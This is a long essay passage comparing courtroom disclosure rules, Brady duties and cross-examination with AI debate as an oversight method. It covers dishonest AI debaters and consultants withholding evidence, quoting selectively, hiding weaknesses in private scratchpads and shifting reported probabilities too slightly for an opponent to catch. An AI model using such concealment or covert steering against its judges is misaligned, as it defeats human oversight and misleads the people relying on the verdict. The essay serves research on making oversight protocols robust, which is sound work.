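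Suppose instead that the buyer has deleted the log. If the buyer should have kept it but didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can recover or replace it, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the seller. The judge may presume that the log was unfavourable only after finding that the buyer meant to deprive the seller of it. Under the theory of unraveling, the judge would assume the worst whenever a party stays silent. Rule 37 sets a stricter condition, presumably because companies also lose data by accident.

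All of this depends on the seller finding out that something is missing. The seller can send up to 25 written questions, which the buyer must answer under oath. One might ask which systems record arrivals. The haulage company's records might also mention a gate check that appears nowhere in the buyer's files. Without such a clue, the seller may accept a false claim that no such records exist and never find out it was false.

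The rules also exempt some material from disclosure. A party ordinarily can't obtain documents that the other side prepared for the lawsuit. Even when a court makes an exception, it must protect the lawyer's "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories". The seller can therefore get the gate log, but not a memo in which the buyer's lawyer describes concerns about it.

### What prosecutors must hand over

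In a criminal case the police have usually done most of the investigating, so the prosecution holds evidence that the defendant has never seen. The American rule on disclosing such evidence comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in a killing, but said that a companion, Charles Boblit, had killed the victim. The prosecution withheld a statement in which Boblit admitted the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the defendant violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith.

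Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the court also made prosecutors responsible for evidence favourable to the defence that only the police know about. The duty is narrower than civil discovery in that it covers only evidence that helps the defendant. But the defence doesn't have to describe what it wants, which matters because it often doesn't know what the police found.

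Evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have led to a better outcome for the defendant. A post on the Wrongful Convictions Blog questions whether anyone can apply this test accurately. The prosecutor has to apply it before the trial, without knowing what the defence will argue and probably believing that the defendant is guilty. If a witness described a man taller than the defendant, the prosecutor may assume that the witness has a poor memory. No judge reviews the decision unless the defence learns that there may be undisclosed evidence.

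England and Wales set a lower threshold. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecutor must disclose material that could reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or assist the defence, without having to predict whether it would change the verdict. The police must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. A disclosure officer lists the relevant material that the prosecution doesn't plan to use, and the defence receives the list of non-sensitive items. In the more serious cases, which go to the Crown Court, the defence must set out its case in a statement, and the prosecutor then reviews the material again. If the defence still thinks something is missing, it can ask a judge to order disclosure.

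The list, which the *Brady* rule doesn't require, gives the defence something specific to ask for. But a police officer still has to recognise what matters and describe it properly. In December 2017, prosecutors in London dropped a rape case against Liam Allan, a student, after the trial had begun. A barrister who had just taken over the prosecution had asked the police for the complainant's phone records, which they had had all along. The records held tens of thousands of messages, some of which badly damaged the case.

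### Concealed evidence in wrongful convictions

The best-known American figures come from the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people whom courts or officials cleared after a conviction. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2021) analysed its first 2,400 cases. Officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of them, which made concealment the most common kind of misconduct. Prosecutors were responsible for most of it, and police for a good deal of the rest.

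The annual figures since then are higher. Officials had failed to disclose favourable evidence in 95 of the 147 exonerations in 2024, or 65%, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026) quotes a count of 55 such cases for 2025. The same passage gives 70 cases of official misconduct as 72% of the year's total, which implies about 97 exonerations, so the 55 cases would be about 57% of them. Two years are too few to show a trend, and the registry keeps adding older cases after each report.

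These figures also don't show how often prosecutors conceal evidence. Concealment is a legal ground for reopening a conviction, so cases that involve it may be more likely to end in exoneration than cases that involve an honest witness's mistake. Most of the 2024 cases with official misconduct involved more than one kind, such as witness tampering or perjury, so disclosure might not have prevented every conviction. On the other hand, exonerations cover only known errors, and Samuel Gross, who led the analysis of the first 2,400 cases, points out in the UCI School of Social Ecology's *government misconduct cause most wrongful convictions* that most wrongful convictions never come to light.

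The law professor Brandon Garrett studied accusations instead of exonerations. According to WYSO (2023), an Ohio public radio station, he looked at roughly 800 cases from 2015 to 2019 in which defendants alleged a *Brady* violation. In 10% of them, prosecutors had failed to hand over evidence important enough to warrant a new trial. This study also leaves out defendants who never suspected that evidence was withheld.

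Breaches often surface late, and partly by luck. Twenty-four years after Leon Benson's conviction, a detective said in an interview that he regarded his handwritten notes as "work product" and did not normally give them to prosecutors. *Mass Exonerations* (2023) points out that the *Brady* rule has no such exception. Even a scrupulous prosecutor could not have handed over notes that the detective had kept back. Sandra Hemme had served more than 43 years for a murder in Missouri when her conviction was overturned because prosecutors had failed to disclose evidence. Karl Fontenot learned only after his murder conviction that the prosecutor and police had held back more than 800 pages, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study is Largest-ever Examination of Brady Violations*.

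Gross and colleagues found that officials, especially prosecutors, were seldom disciplined for misconduct, and WYSO found that some prosecutors who had withheld evidence later advanced in their careers. A rule requiring AI debaters to disclose damaging evidence would probably achieve little if nobody could detect a breach.

### Reading out half an email

A party can also mislead by quoting only part of a document that everyone has. Suppose the buyer's manager wrote to the seller, "Your crates arrived on 27 February, but they contained the wrong parts." At trial, the seller's lawyer reads out only "Your crates arrived on 27 February."

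Federal Rule of Evidence 106, the rule of completeness, lets the buyer's lawyer insist that the jury immediately hear any other part of the email, or any other statement, that it ought in fairness to consider at the same time. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has applied to spoken statements as well as written ones, and the seller can't block the rest of the email by calling it hearsay. The judge decides what fairness requires, so the rule doesn't automatically bring in the manager's whole correspondence.

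The rule is useful because the buyer might otherwise have to wait until its own turn to present evidence, perhaps days later, when the jurors have already formed a view of what happened. But it still depends on the buyer's lawyer knowing what the rest of the email contains.

AI debates with verified quotations have no equivalent of compelled disclosure. The software will verify a quotation of half a sentence, and the opponent can supply the rest only in a later speech and out of its own allowance. The judge may decide before then. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 25% of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement.

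The software could easily display the sentences on either side of every quotation. That would have exposed the trick with the email without anyone having to decide what is fair, but it wouldn't help with a story in which the correction comes twenty pages later.

### When the opponent has the same text

In hidden-text tasks, the opponent serves much of the purpose that discovery serves in court. Both debaters can read the whole story, so neither needs to request passages from the other or trust the other to decide what is relevant.

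Khan and colleagues examined how this works when it fails. Their human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each one, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and noted what had gone wrong. The most common causes were these (a verdict could have more than one):

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
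|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the consultant | 74% | (not applicable) |
| Side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Side with the right answer did not properly answer its opponent | (not applicable) | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge believed the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | (not applicable) |

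Multiplying these shares by the error rates makes them comparable. Withheld evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 16% of all consultancies (74% of the 22% that ended in error), and poor quotations by the honest side did so in about 8% of all debates (67% of 12%).

Consultants with the wrong answer often quoted real passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. The judges suspected this and asked for contrary evidence, whereas a lawyer in their position would have demanded the whole file. The consultants usually offered none, and the judges then couldn't tell whether a consultant was honest and had none to give or was dishonest and withholding it.

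The debates often went wrong because the honest debater did not use a line from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved an opponent's claim, despite having access to it. Some debaters repeated an old quotation instead of looking for a new one. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in debates between people. The honest side failed to present important evidence when it was needed in 46% of the mistaken debates, a sample of only about two dozen.

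So when an opponent has the same text, whether concealed evidence comes out depends on whether the opponent can find it. That is probably progress, because developers can expect better models to search better, whereas a more capable consultant would presumably hide things better. But stronger debaters will also be better at defending wrong answers, and neither experiment can settle which effect will be larger in the long run.

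A duty to disclose might have helped even here. The debater with the wrong answer had to plan its case around the most damaging passages, so it may have known about lines that its opponent overlooked. A rule could require each debater to submit, before the debate, the three passages that most hurt its own side. A debater could submit three harmless passages instead, so the judge would need some way to notice. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues tried any disclosure rule.

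The amount of material also matters. The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), short enough for a debater to read in full. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well debate would work on questions that require much more evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. An opponent with access to a million documents may never open the one that matters. Litigants face this problem too, and Rule 34 addresses part of it by requiring a party to produce documents either as it normally keeps them or sorted to match the request, which makes it harder to hide a gate log among thousands of invoices.

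### Evidence that only one debater holds

An opponent can't produce a document that it has never seen. Suppose two models argue about whether a new coating makes machine parts last longer, and one of them can order laboratory tests. Suppose also that the coating does nothing, and that each test has a 5% chance of appearing to show a benefit anyway. If the model runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one favourable result is

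1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The model shows the judge that one report, which is genuine, and quotation software would verify every word. The opponent can argue that a single test proves little, but it can't tell the judge about the other 19, because it doesn't know they took place.

If the opponent can order tests too, it can repeat this one, and the trick will probably fail. A duty to disclose therefore matters less for repeatable experiments than for one-off observations. A debater may have interviewed a witness who has since become unavailable, read a sensor before someone reset it, or searched a database that its opponent can't open. The opponent is then like a defendant who doesn't know what the police found.

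Khan and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that stronger models may have learned things in training that they can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. Two copies of one model will have learned much the same things, so each can at least recognise when the other leaves something out, but two models from different developers may not be able to. Khan and colleagues' main tests avoid this difficulty because a model debates a copy of itself. Such experiments may therefore make debate look safer than it would be between different systems.

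Each model in Khan and colleagues' debates also had a scratchpad for working out what to say, which neither the judge nor the opponent could see. A debater could note there that page nine ruled out its assigned answer and then argue for the answer anyway. The opponent didn't need the note, because it could read the story itself. If the question had had no source text, the scratchpad might have been the only place where the weakness was written down.

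The scratchpad resembles the memo by the buyer's lawyer, which civil procedure protects. The usual justification is that lawyers serve their clients better when they can assess a case frankly on paper without expecting the other side to read it. The opponent loses little, because the underlying evidence remains open to discovery. Neither reason carries over well to AI debate. A debater has no client, and where the facts exist only in its reasoning, protecting the reasoning also keeps the facts from the opponent.

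### Opening logs, reasoning and model internals

For experiments and searches, a log would be the simplest substitute for a legal duty to disclose. If every test goes through a tool that records it, and the opponent and judge receive the whole record, the model with the coating has to explain 19 failures. The debater no longer decides what is relevant, and nobody has to guess what to ask for. The log would have to be outside the debater's control, and it would miss anything done outside the tool. The debaters in the studies by Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues only read a story and wrote arguments, so the results can't show how much a log would add.

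Opening the scratchpad is technically just as easy, but its contents are less trustworthy than a log's. Michael and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave misleading explanations of their own reasoning. Training could make this worse, because if a judge reads the scratchpad and the debater's reward depends on the verdict, the debater has an incentive to use the scratchpad to persuade the judge.

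Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of proposals for building safe advanced AI included a form of debate combined with transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internal workings. If such a tool worked, a judge could in principle learn that a debater did not believe its own claim. The debate experiments with stories and quotations did not try this proposal.

### True fragments and unsupported conclusions

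*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence, though it did not involve debaters. The study tested what models conclude from genuine but selected information, using 1,090 false or unverified rumours that had circulated on Twitter during six news events. For each rumour, a model read posts that were consistent with the factual record and did not present the rumour as established, then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

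Overall, 12 of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The exhibits were all accurate, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude-4.5-Haiku, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be harder to mislead.

Hu and colleagues then gave a separate judge model the posts and five reports by models that had already read them. Each report included the model's reasoning and confidence. The judge still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours, depending on which group of models had written the reports. A majority vote did no better. The five reports were all based on the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

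This is relevant to the proposal to disclose a debater's reasoning, because the judge had both the evidence and the explanations and still often failed to notice that they didn't match. It is only a partial test, because the models wrote their explanations for a reader instead of in a private scratchpad, a single fairly small model served as judge, and nobody was assigned to argue against the rumour.

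Besides examining the models' written answers, the researchers measured how much each post, on its own, changed the probability of the answer "true" in six open models. This measurement did find what was persuading the model. In sets of posts that had already misled a reference model, removing the most influential post changed acceptance to rejection in 15.5% of cases on average, compared with 4.8% for a randomly chosen post.

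Good evidence persuades models in much the same way. The researchers tried using the variation in influence between posts as a warning sign, with a threshold based on short, simple fragments. In a controlled test with known facts, 81% to 100% of the sets that really did support their claims exceeded the threshold and would have been wrongly flagged. A judge using this method could learn which exhibit influenced a model most, but not whether that influence was justified. The method relied on the probabilities of a model's answers, and tools that examine its internal activity might reveal more.

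Checking for direct support helped. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that tests whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim. In their example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official notice of the closure establishes it. When the posts strongly promote a claim and none directly supports it, the monitor warns the model, which may then answer "uncertain".

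The monitor raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The test used 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and counted "uncertain" as a correct response to a rumour, so a model that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% when the researchers had replaced the real names with fictional ones, and lower with the real names. Some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to withhold judgement. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring the two effects separately.

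The monitor also looks for a single post that settles whether a claim is true. It found one for 38.8% of the true claims and 6.3% of the rumours, so it would often raise doubts about a true claim that depends on combining two facts. Many conclusions in court depend on combining facts. For example, showing that parts came on time takes both the receipt, which gives the date they arrived, and the contract, which gives the deadline.

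In an AI debate, the opponent could do some of the monitor's work by pointing out that no exhibit contains what the other side claims. The writer who objected in 2022 that a story never mentions bounty hunters did this. If the opponent has access to the full record, it can also show the judge the airport's notice that flights have resumed, which the monitor can't do. If only the other debater has seen that notice, the judge will learn of it only through a log or a duty to disclose.

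## Cross-examination and the judging of a single disputed step

Documents and logs hold only part of the evidence in most disputes. Courts get the rest by questioning people about what they remember. Suppose the buyer's warehouse clerk testifies that no truck came before 4 March. The seller's lawyer may then cross-examine the clerk, usually with leading questions, which suggest the answer ("You signed this receipt, didn't you?").

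The lawyer can compare the testimony with the clerk's earlier statements, documents and what other witnesses say. If the clerk complained to a manager on 2 March that the crates were blocking the aisle, the lawyer can read that message out. The lawyer can also produce the signed receipt and call the driver who handed over the crates. Much of the force of cross-examination therefore comes from evidence outside the witness's own account. A lawyer without such evidence can still ask about details and hope for a contradiction, but a well-prepared witness may not supply one.

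The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote two sceptics. The legal historian John Langbein called Wigmore's praise "nothing more than an article of faith". Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, wrote that a skilful cross-examiner uses tricks to "make a truthful witness look like a liar". Wigmore himself warned, soon after the famous line, that a lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood".

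### When questioning makes a court less accurate

Researchers have little empirical evidence on how well cross-examination works, so Fluet and Lanzi built a model of it. In their model, as in the theory of unraveling, a party can hide evidence but can't forge it. The plaintiff shows the court one favourable document, and the court can't tell whether the plaintiff is hiding a second one that would decide the case the other way. Cross-examination tests for hidden evidence, but some honest plaintiffs fail the test and some dishonest ones pass.

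Suppose 100 sellers each show the court a favourable document. Of these, 60 are honest and deserve to win, and 40 are hiding a document that proves them wrong. Without cross-examination, the court's best guess is that each seller is honest, so it finds for all 100 and makes 40 mistakes.

The buyer's lawyer decides how harsh the questions are, and harsher questions trip up more sellers, both honest and dishonest. Suppose that questions which trip up a share *a* of the honest sellers trip up a share *a*^(1/5) of the dishonest ones, as in Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example. The lawyer wants as many sellers as possible to fail, but the court will rule against those who fail only if at least half of them are hiding something. The harshest questions that meet this condition trip up 36 of the honest sellers (60%) and 36 of the dishonest ones (90%). The court now wrongly rejects 36 honest sellers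 and wrongly believes the four dishonest ones who passed. It still makes 40 mistakes, but most of them now harm honest sellers instead of buyers.

The result is the same with other numbers. The lawyer keeps pushing until the sellers who fail are evenly split, so a ruling against them is wrong as often as a ruling in their favour.

Cross-examination also discourages both sides from looking for evidence. Each side gains less from finding a document if harsh questions may discredit it, and each can attack the other's document instead of searching for a better one. In Fluet and Lanzi's example, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence falls from 86% to 79%, and the defendant's falls from 50% to 31%. The court ends up less informed than it would be without cross-examination.

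The remedy is re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions. A cross-examiner stops before the question that would let the witness explain, and the re-examiner asks it. This rescues some dishonest sellers, but it rescues a larger number of honest ones and gives the cross-examiner less to gain from harsh questions. In the example with 100 sellers, about 5 honest and 24 dishonest ones still fail after both rounds. The court makes about 21 mistakes, the fewest that this kind of questioning allows. The seller still has less reason to search for evidence than in a court without cross-examination, so the overall effect can be good or bad.

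The model leaves out witnesses who lie under questioning and assumes a court that accounts perfectly for each lawyer's tactics. It still shows a risk for any AI debate in which one debater questions the other and chooses which answers the judge sees.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

Debate designers first turned to cross-examination to deal with evasive debaters. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of research at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about physics puzzles. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates with free-form text fell short of this even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject.

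Ambiguous words caused much of the trouble. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floats in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the combined displacement of ice and air increased, and it doesn't. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could switch to the meaning that made it true. The opponent had only 250 characters to explain this to a judge who already found the physics confusing.

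Under the new rules, the opponent may put a question to a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after it wrote the argument. The copy knows nothing of what followed, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. The opponent asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air:

- If the copy answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub.
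- If it answers "the ice and the air", the opponent attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If different copies give different answers, or none will commit to one, the opponent shows the judge the exchange.

This is easy to arrange with a language model because a developer can remove the earlier messages from what the model reads and ask the question again, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a version for teams of two, which they had not tested. One partner leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the early part of the debate. The opposing team wins if it can tell the two partners' answers apart. Courts take a similar precaution when they keep witnesses outside while others testify.

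In theory, cross-examination extends debate from the class PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. This check can pass through stages too large for anyone to describe to the judge, but an opponent can still ask copies of the debater from the start of the debate about any single bit of any stage. The copies' answers work like a record that the debater has committed to without writing it down. The argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so that the honest one can predict how the copies will answer.

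The rules let a debater ask its question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes, a weakness that Fluet and Lanzi's model helps to explain. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The honest side then needs something like re-examination, where it can show how its copies usually answer. Barnes and colleagues let debaters object to what the other side presents, but in very little space.

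### What consistency can prove

When the debaters dispute what the first debater meant, cross-examining a copy of that debater comes close to an outside check. The system records the copy's answer, so the judge doesn't have to trust either debater's account. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says cross-examination catches a debater who defines one term differently in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last part would miss the change.

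For a question about the world, the copy's answer is just another statement by a debater. In the debate about the machine parts, an opponent could ask ten copies of the seller's model when the truck arrived, and all ten might answer "27 February". The judge would learn that the model answers consistently, but not whether a truck came.

Questions about details that the debater didn't plan can reveal more. If asked what colour the truck was, a model with a real record of the delivery should give the same answer every time. Copies of a model that made the truck up may disagree, but they may also all say it was white, because copies of the same model tend to make the same guesses. An honest model that didn't know the colour might also give several answers if it guessed instead of saying so. In court, a lawyer could check the answer against the haulage company's records, but the judge of this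 debate can only compare it with the other copies' answers.

Barnes and colleagues deliberately avoided questions of this sort. They had tried a puzzle about the strange behaviour of a slinky, a toy made from a loose coiled spring. Videos showed what the slinky does, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater knows the answer only from observation, whereas a court would have played the video to establish what the slinky does.

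### Choosing one step for the judge to check

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks an oracle about a single disputed step, which adds a check that neither debater controls. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need to do only limited work. In Irving and colleagues' original theory, an honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps to win. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the honest debater needs only slightly more time than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

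One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A model follows a user's plan to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. It records its reasons for each decision, such as the passage that made it exclude a study. A second model follows along and can object to a decision, which then goes to human raters, who never have to read the whole review.

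People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the first model has to predict what share of raters would find one. It might predict three quarters for a particular study. If the second model objects, the judge collects real ratings. The first model wins if the actual share is close enough to three quarters and loses otherwise.

The formal protocol breaks the work into *T* steps, each of which adds a 0 or a 1 to the record. It handles each step as follows:

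1. The first model, Alice, states the probability that the next entry should be 1, given the entries it depends on.
2. Alice and the second model, Bob, each get a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. Alice writes 1 if the result is no higher than the stated probability, and 0 if it is higher. Neither model can steer this choice alone, because one honest random number is enough to make the result random.
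4. Bob may dispute the stated probability. The judge then samples the oracle's answer to that step many times and compares the average with Alice's figure.

If Bob never objects, the last entry is the answer.

The proof also requires that small errors in the oracle's probabilities don't add up to a large error in the final answer. If every probability shifts by at most ε, the probability that the final answer is "yes" must shift by less than *K*ε, where *K* is a constant. The average answer in an opinion survey is robust in this way, but whether an odd number of people answered "yes" is not, because a single changed reply reverses it.

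### The price of one check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the number of samples the judge needs for a disputed step as

*r* = 192 × *d*² × log 100, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up.

The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the proof does so indirectly. It uses the fact that an average of *r* samples is off by *s* or more with probability below 2e^(−*s*²*r*/3). With *s* = 1/(8*d*), that becomes 2e^(−*r*/(192*d*²)). The proof needs this to be 1/50, which the formula for *r* achieves only with the natural logarithm, about 4.605. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and

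*r* = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

At half a minute per rating, settling one step would take about 166,000 hours. It takes so long because Alice loses if the stated probability differs from the judge's average by 1/600 or more, a sixth of a percentage point. Doubling *K* to 2 would quadruple the number of samples.

The protocol also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. To be 99% sure of the result, developers would need to take the majority result of about 130 independent runs, by a rough calculation. A tighter proof might improve these numbers considerably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust that version.

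But *T* doesn't appear in the formula for *r*, so the judge needs 19.9 million samples whether the work has a thousand steps or a trillion. The debaters' work does grow with *T*, because they estimate a probability at every step, but they base these estimates on their own predictions of human judgement instead of asking people. After training, the developers stop consulting people and accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

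Many disputes also take far less work to settle. For example, one query to a reliable oracle is enough to settle whether the gate log has an entry for 27 February, because that question has a definite answer.

### When the oracle is wrong

The theory defines the correct answer as the one the whole computation would reach using the oracle's replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that debate proofs treat human judgements as the standard of correctness. Suppose the clock at the buyer's gate is five days fast, so the log records the truck on 4 March. A model that truthfully states 27 February loses the disputed step, even though everyone followed the protocol.

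Taking more samples helps when people disagree at random, but if most of them share a mistake, a larger sample only measures the mistake more precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls the missing condition "good human input". Random errors should cancel out during training, so the danger is systematic error, for example from claims that play on people's biases. It can enter through the human judges or through a model trained to imitate them. Developers could test judges on mathematical debates with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may do badly elsewhere. The sketch treats this as one of the hardest parts of the safety argument. Its suggested improvements include giving judges better tools and letting debaters block kinds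 of claims that people tend to get wrong.

A judge can also make mistakes when carrying out a sound check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who questions a single AI system and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected by mistake. If the person makes a mistake on 2% of checks, and every mistake fails the claim, a true claim survives 50 checks with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. This is a reason to give a judge one small step to check, as doubly-efficient debate does, instead of the whole argument.

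A thought experiment from an online discussion of AI debate shows how far a small check can reach. A time traveller tells a judge in the year 1800 that they played the video game Fortnite earlier that day, and an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The full case for the claim would have to explain computers, screens and the internet, with more branches than anyone could ever read. The debate follows only one branch. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the dispute may narrow to whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other apart slightly. The judge can try this, and never has to understand a games console. (Rubber balloons date from the 1820s, so the traveller would have to bring some. A careful judge might prefer to rub a piece of local amber.)

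The balloons are a real outside check, but only on the claim about electricity. A sensible opponent would accept that electricity exists and dispute that the traveller had played that day. No experiment available in 1800 could settle that, and the judge would be in the same position as with the truck.

### How few queries a judge needs

Two papers from 2026 calculate how little a judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read. They treat a problem as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million gates and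 43 for a trillion.

No method can do much better. If a judge reads *k* bits and uses each one to decide where to look next, there are fewer than 2^*k* places the judge could look. So if every bit of an *n*-bit input might affect the answer, the judge needs at least about log₂ *n* queries. The paper's estimate of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits comes from this bound. Problems that need circuits much larger than their input take more queries, though the number still grows slowly.

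These 20 or so queries take far less work than the 20 million samples because each query reads a definite bit, while the samples estimate how a population of people would divide on a matter of judgement. Most of the bits only give the location of the gate Bob disputes. The judge checks anything outside the debate only at the end, and only if the disputed gate draws on the original input, which the judge can read directly. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and how much work it would take to include human judgements is still an open question.

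Bob may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which he doesn't have to. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them are and do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers qualify, so Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of them. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds Alice counted, and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of choosing a misdescribed one.

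If Alice instead asserts that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol bans arguments this fragile. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in its parts, and Alice loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ. In the first case the sensitivity is 4, matching Bob's one-in-four chance.

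Each paper's correctness may depend on further claims, so the debate repeats the process for *d* levels before a person judges the final claim. Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d* per run. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, this probability is at least 1/64, and about 293 runs would catch a false answer with 99% probability. If each claim depended on 99 others, a judge who examined every final claim would have to check about 970,000. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^*d* in any protocol that can only ask people for their judgements and can't examine how they reach them.

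The ban on fragile arguments limits what Alice can prove. An argument with a thousand essential steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. The protocol is therefore much more useful for conclusions supported by many overlapping pieces of evidence than for long chains of deductions. The seller's case in court passes easily because it needs both the receipt and the contract but nothing else, which gives it a sensitivity of 2.

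### A correct verdict that still steers the judge

All these guarantees concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask what else a judge learns during the debate. Their example is a debate about the safety of a bridge that is in fact unsafe. A debater can prove this in many ways, so one that also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose true evidence that suggests it. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view on a question that nobody debated. In an American court, the other side could object that the maintenance evidence is irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, but in doubly-efficient debate Bob can object only that a step is inaccurate.

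Holland and colleagues show that this can happen even when the debater reports only probabilities. Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and moves every reported probability slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. For *d* = 150, the limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, which is too small for Bob to dispute at any single step.

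The total effect of the shifts on the record grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, while the random variation grows only in proportion to the square root of *T*. The record reveals much of the hidden fact once *T* is around one divided by the square of the shift, or several million steps for a shift of 1/2,400. The theorem measures how much information the record contains, but it doesn't show that a person reading the record would notice the pattern or change their mind because of it. Choosing which photographs of a bridge to show would probably influence a human judge much more than these shifts would.

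As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob make a second kind of objection, that Alice's recent figures have all drifted in one direction. Averaging over the last *W* steps reveals a steady shift of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so 256 steps are enough to expose a shift of 1/2,400. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, and one who makes such shifts wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge then has to check a series of steps instead of one. A debater can also respond with smaller shifts, and if they are a tenth of the size, the judge has to check a hundred times as many steps to expose them.

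## Claims the judge can test with tools, counterexamples or proofs

For some claims, software can already serve as the oracle in doubly-efficient debate. Each tool settles something narrower than the debaters' dispute, though, so the judge still has to trust whatever connects the two. The main kinds of check are these, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What the judge still has to trust |
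|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem and its proof, written as code | Acceptance or an error | That the coded theorem matches the question, and that the checker works |
| Test run | A program and an input | The program's output | That the expected output is right and, after a pass, that other inputs would pass too |
| Calculation | Numbers and a formula | A number | That the numbers are true and the formula fits the question |
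| Search | A query | Documents | That the documents are reliable, current and relevant |

### Proofs that software checks

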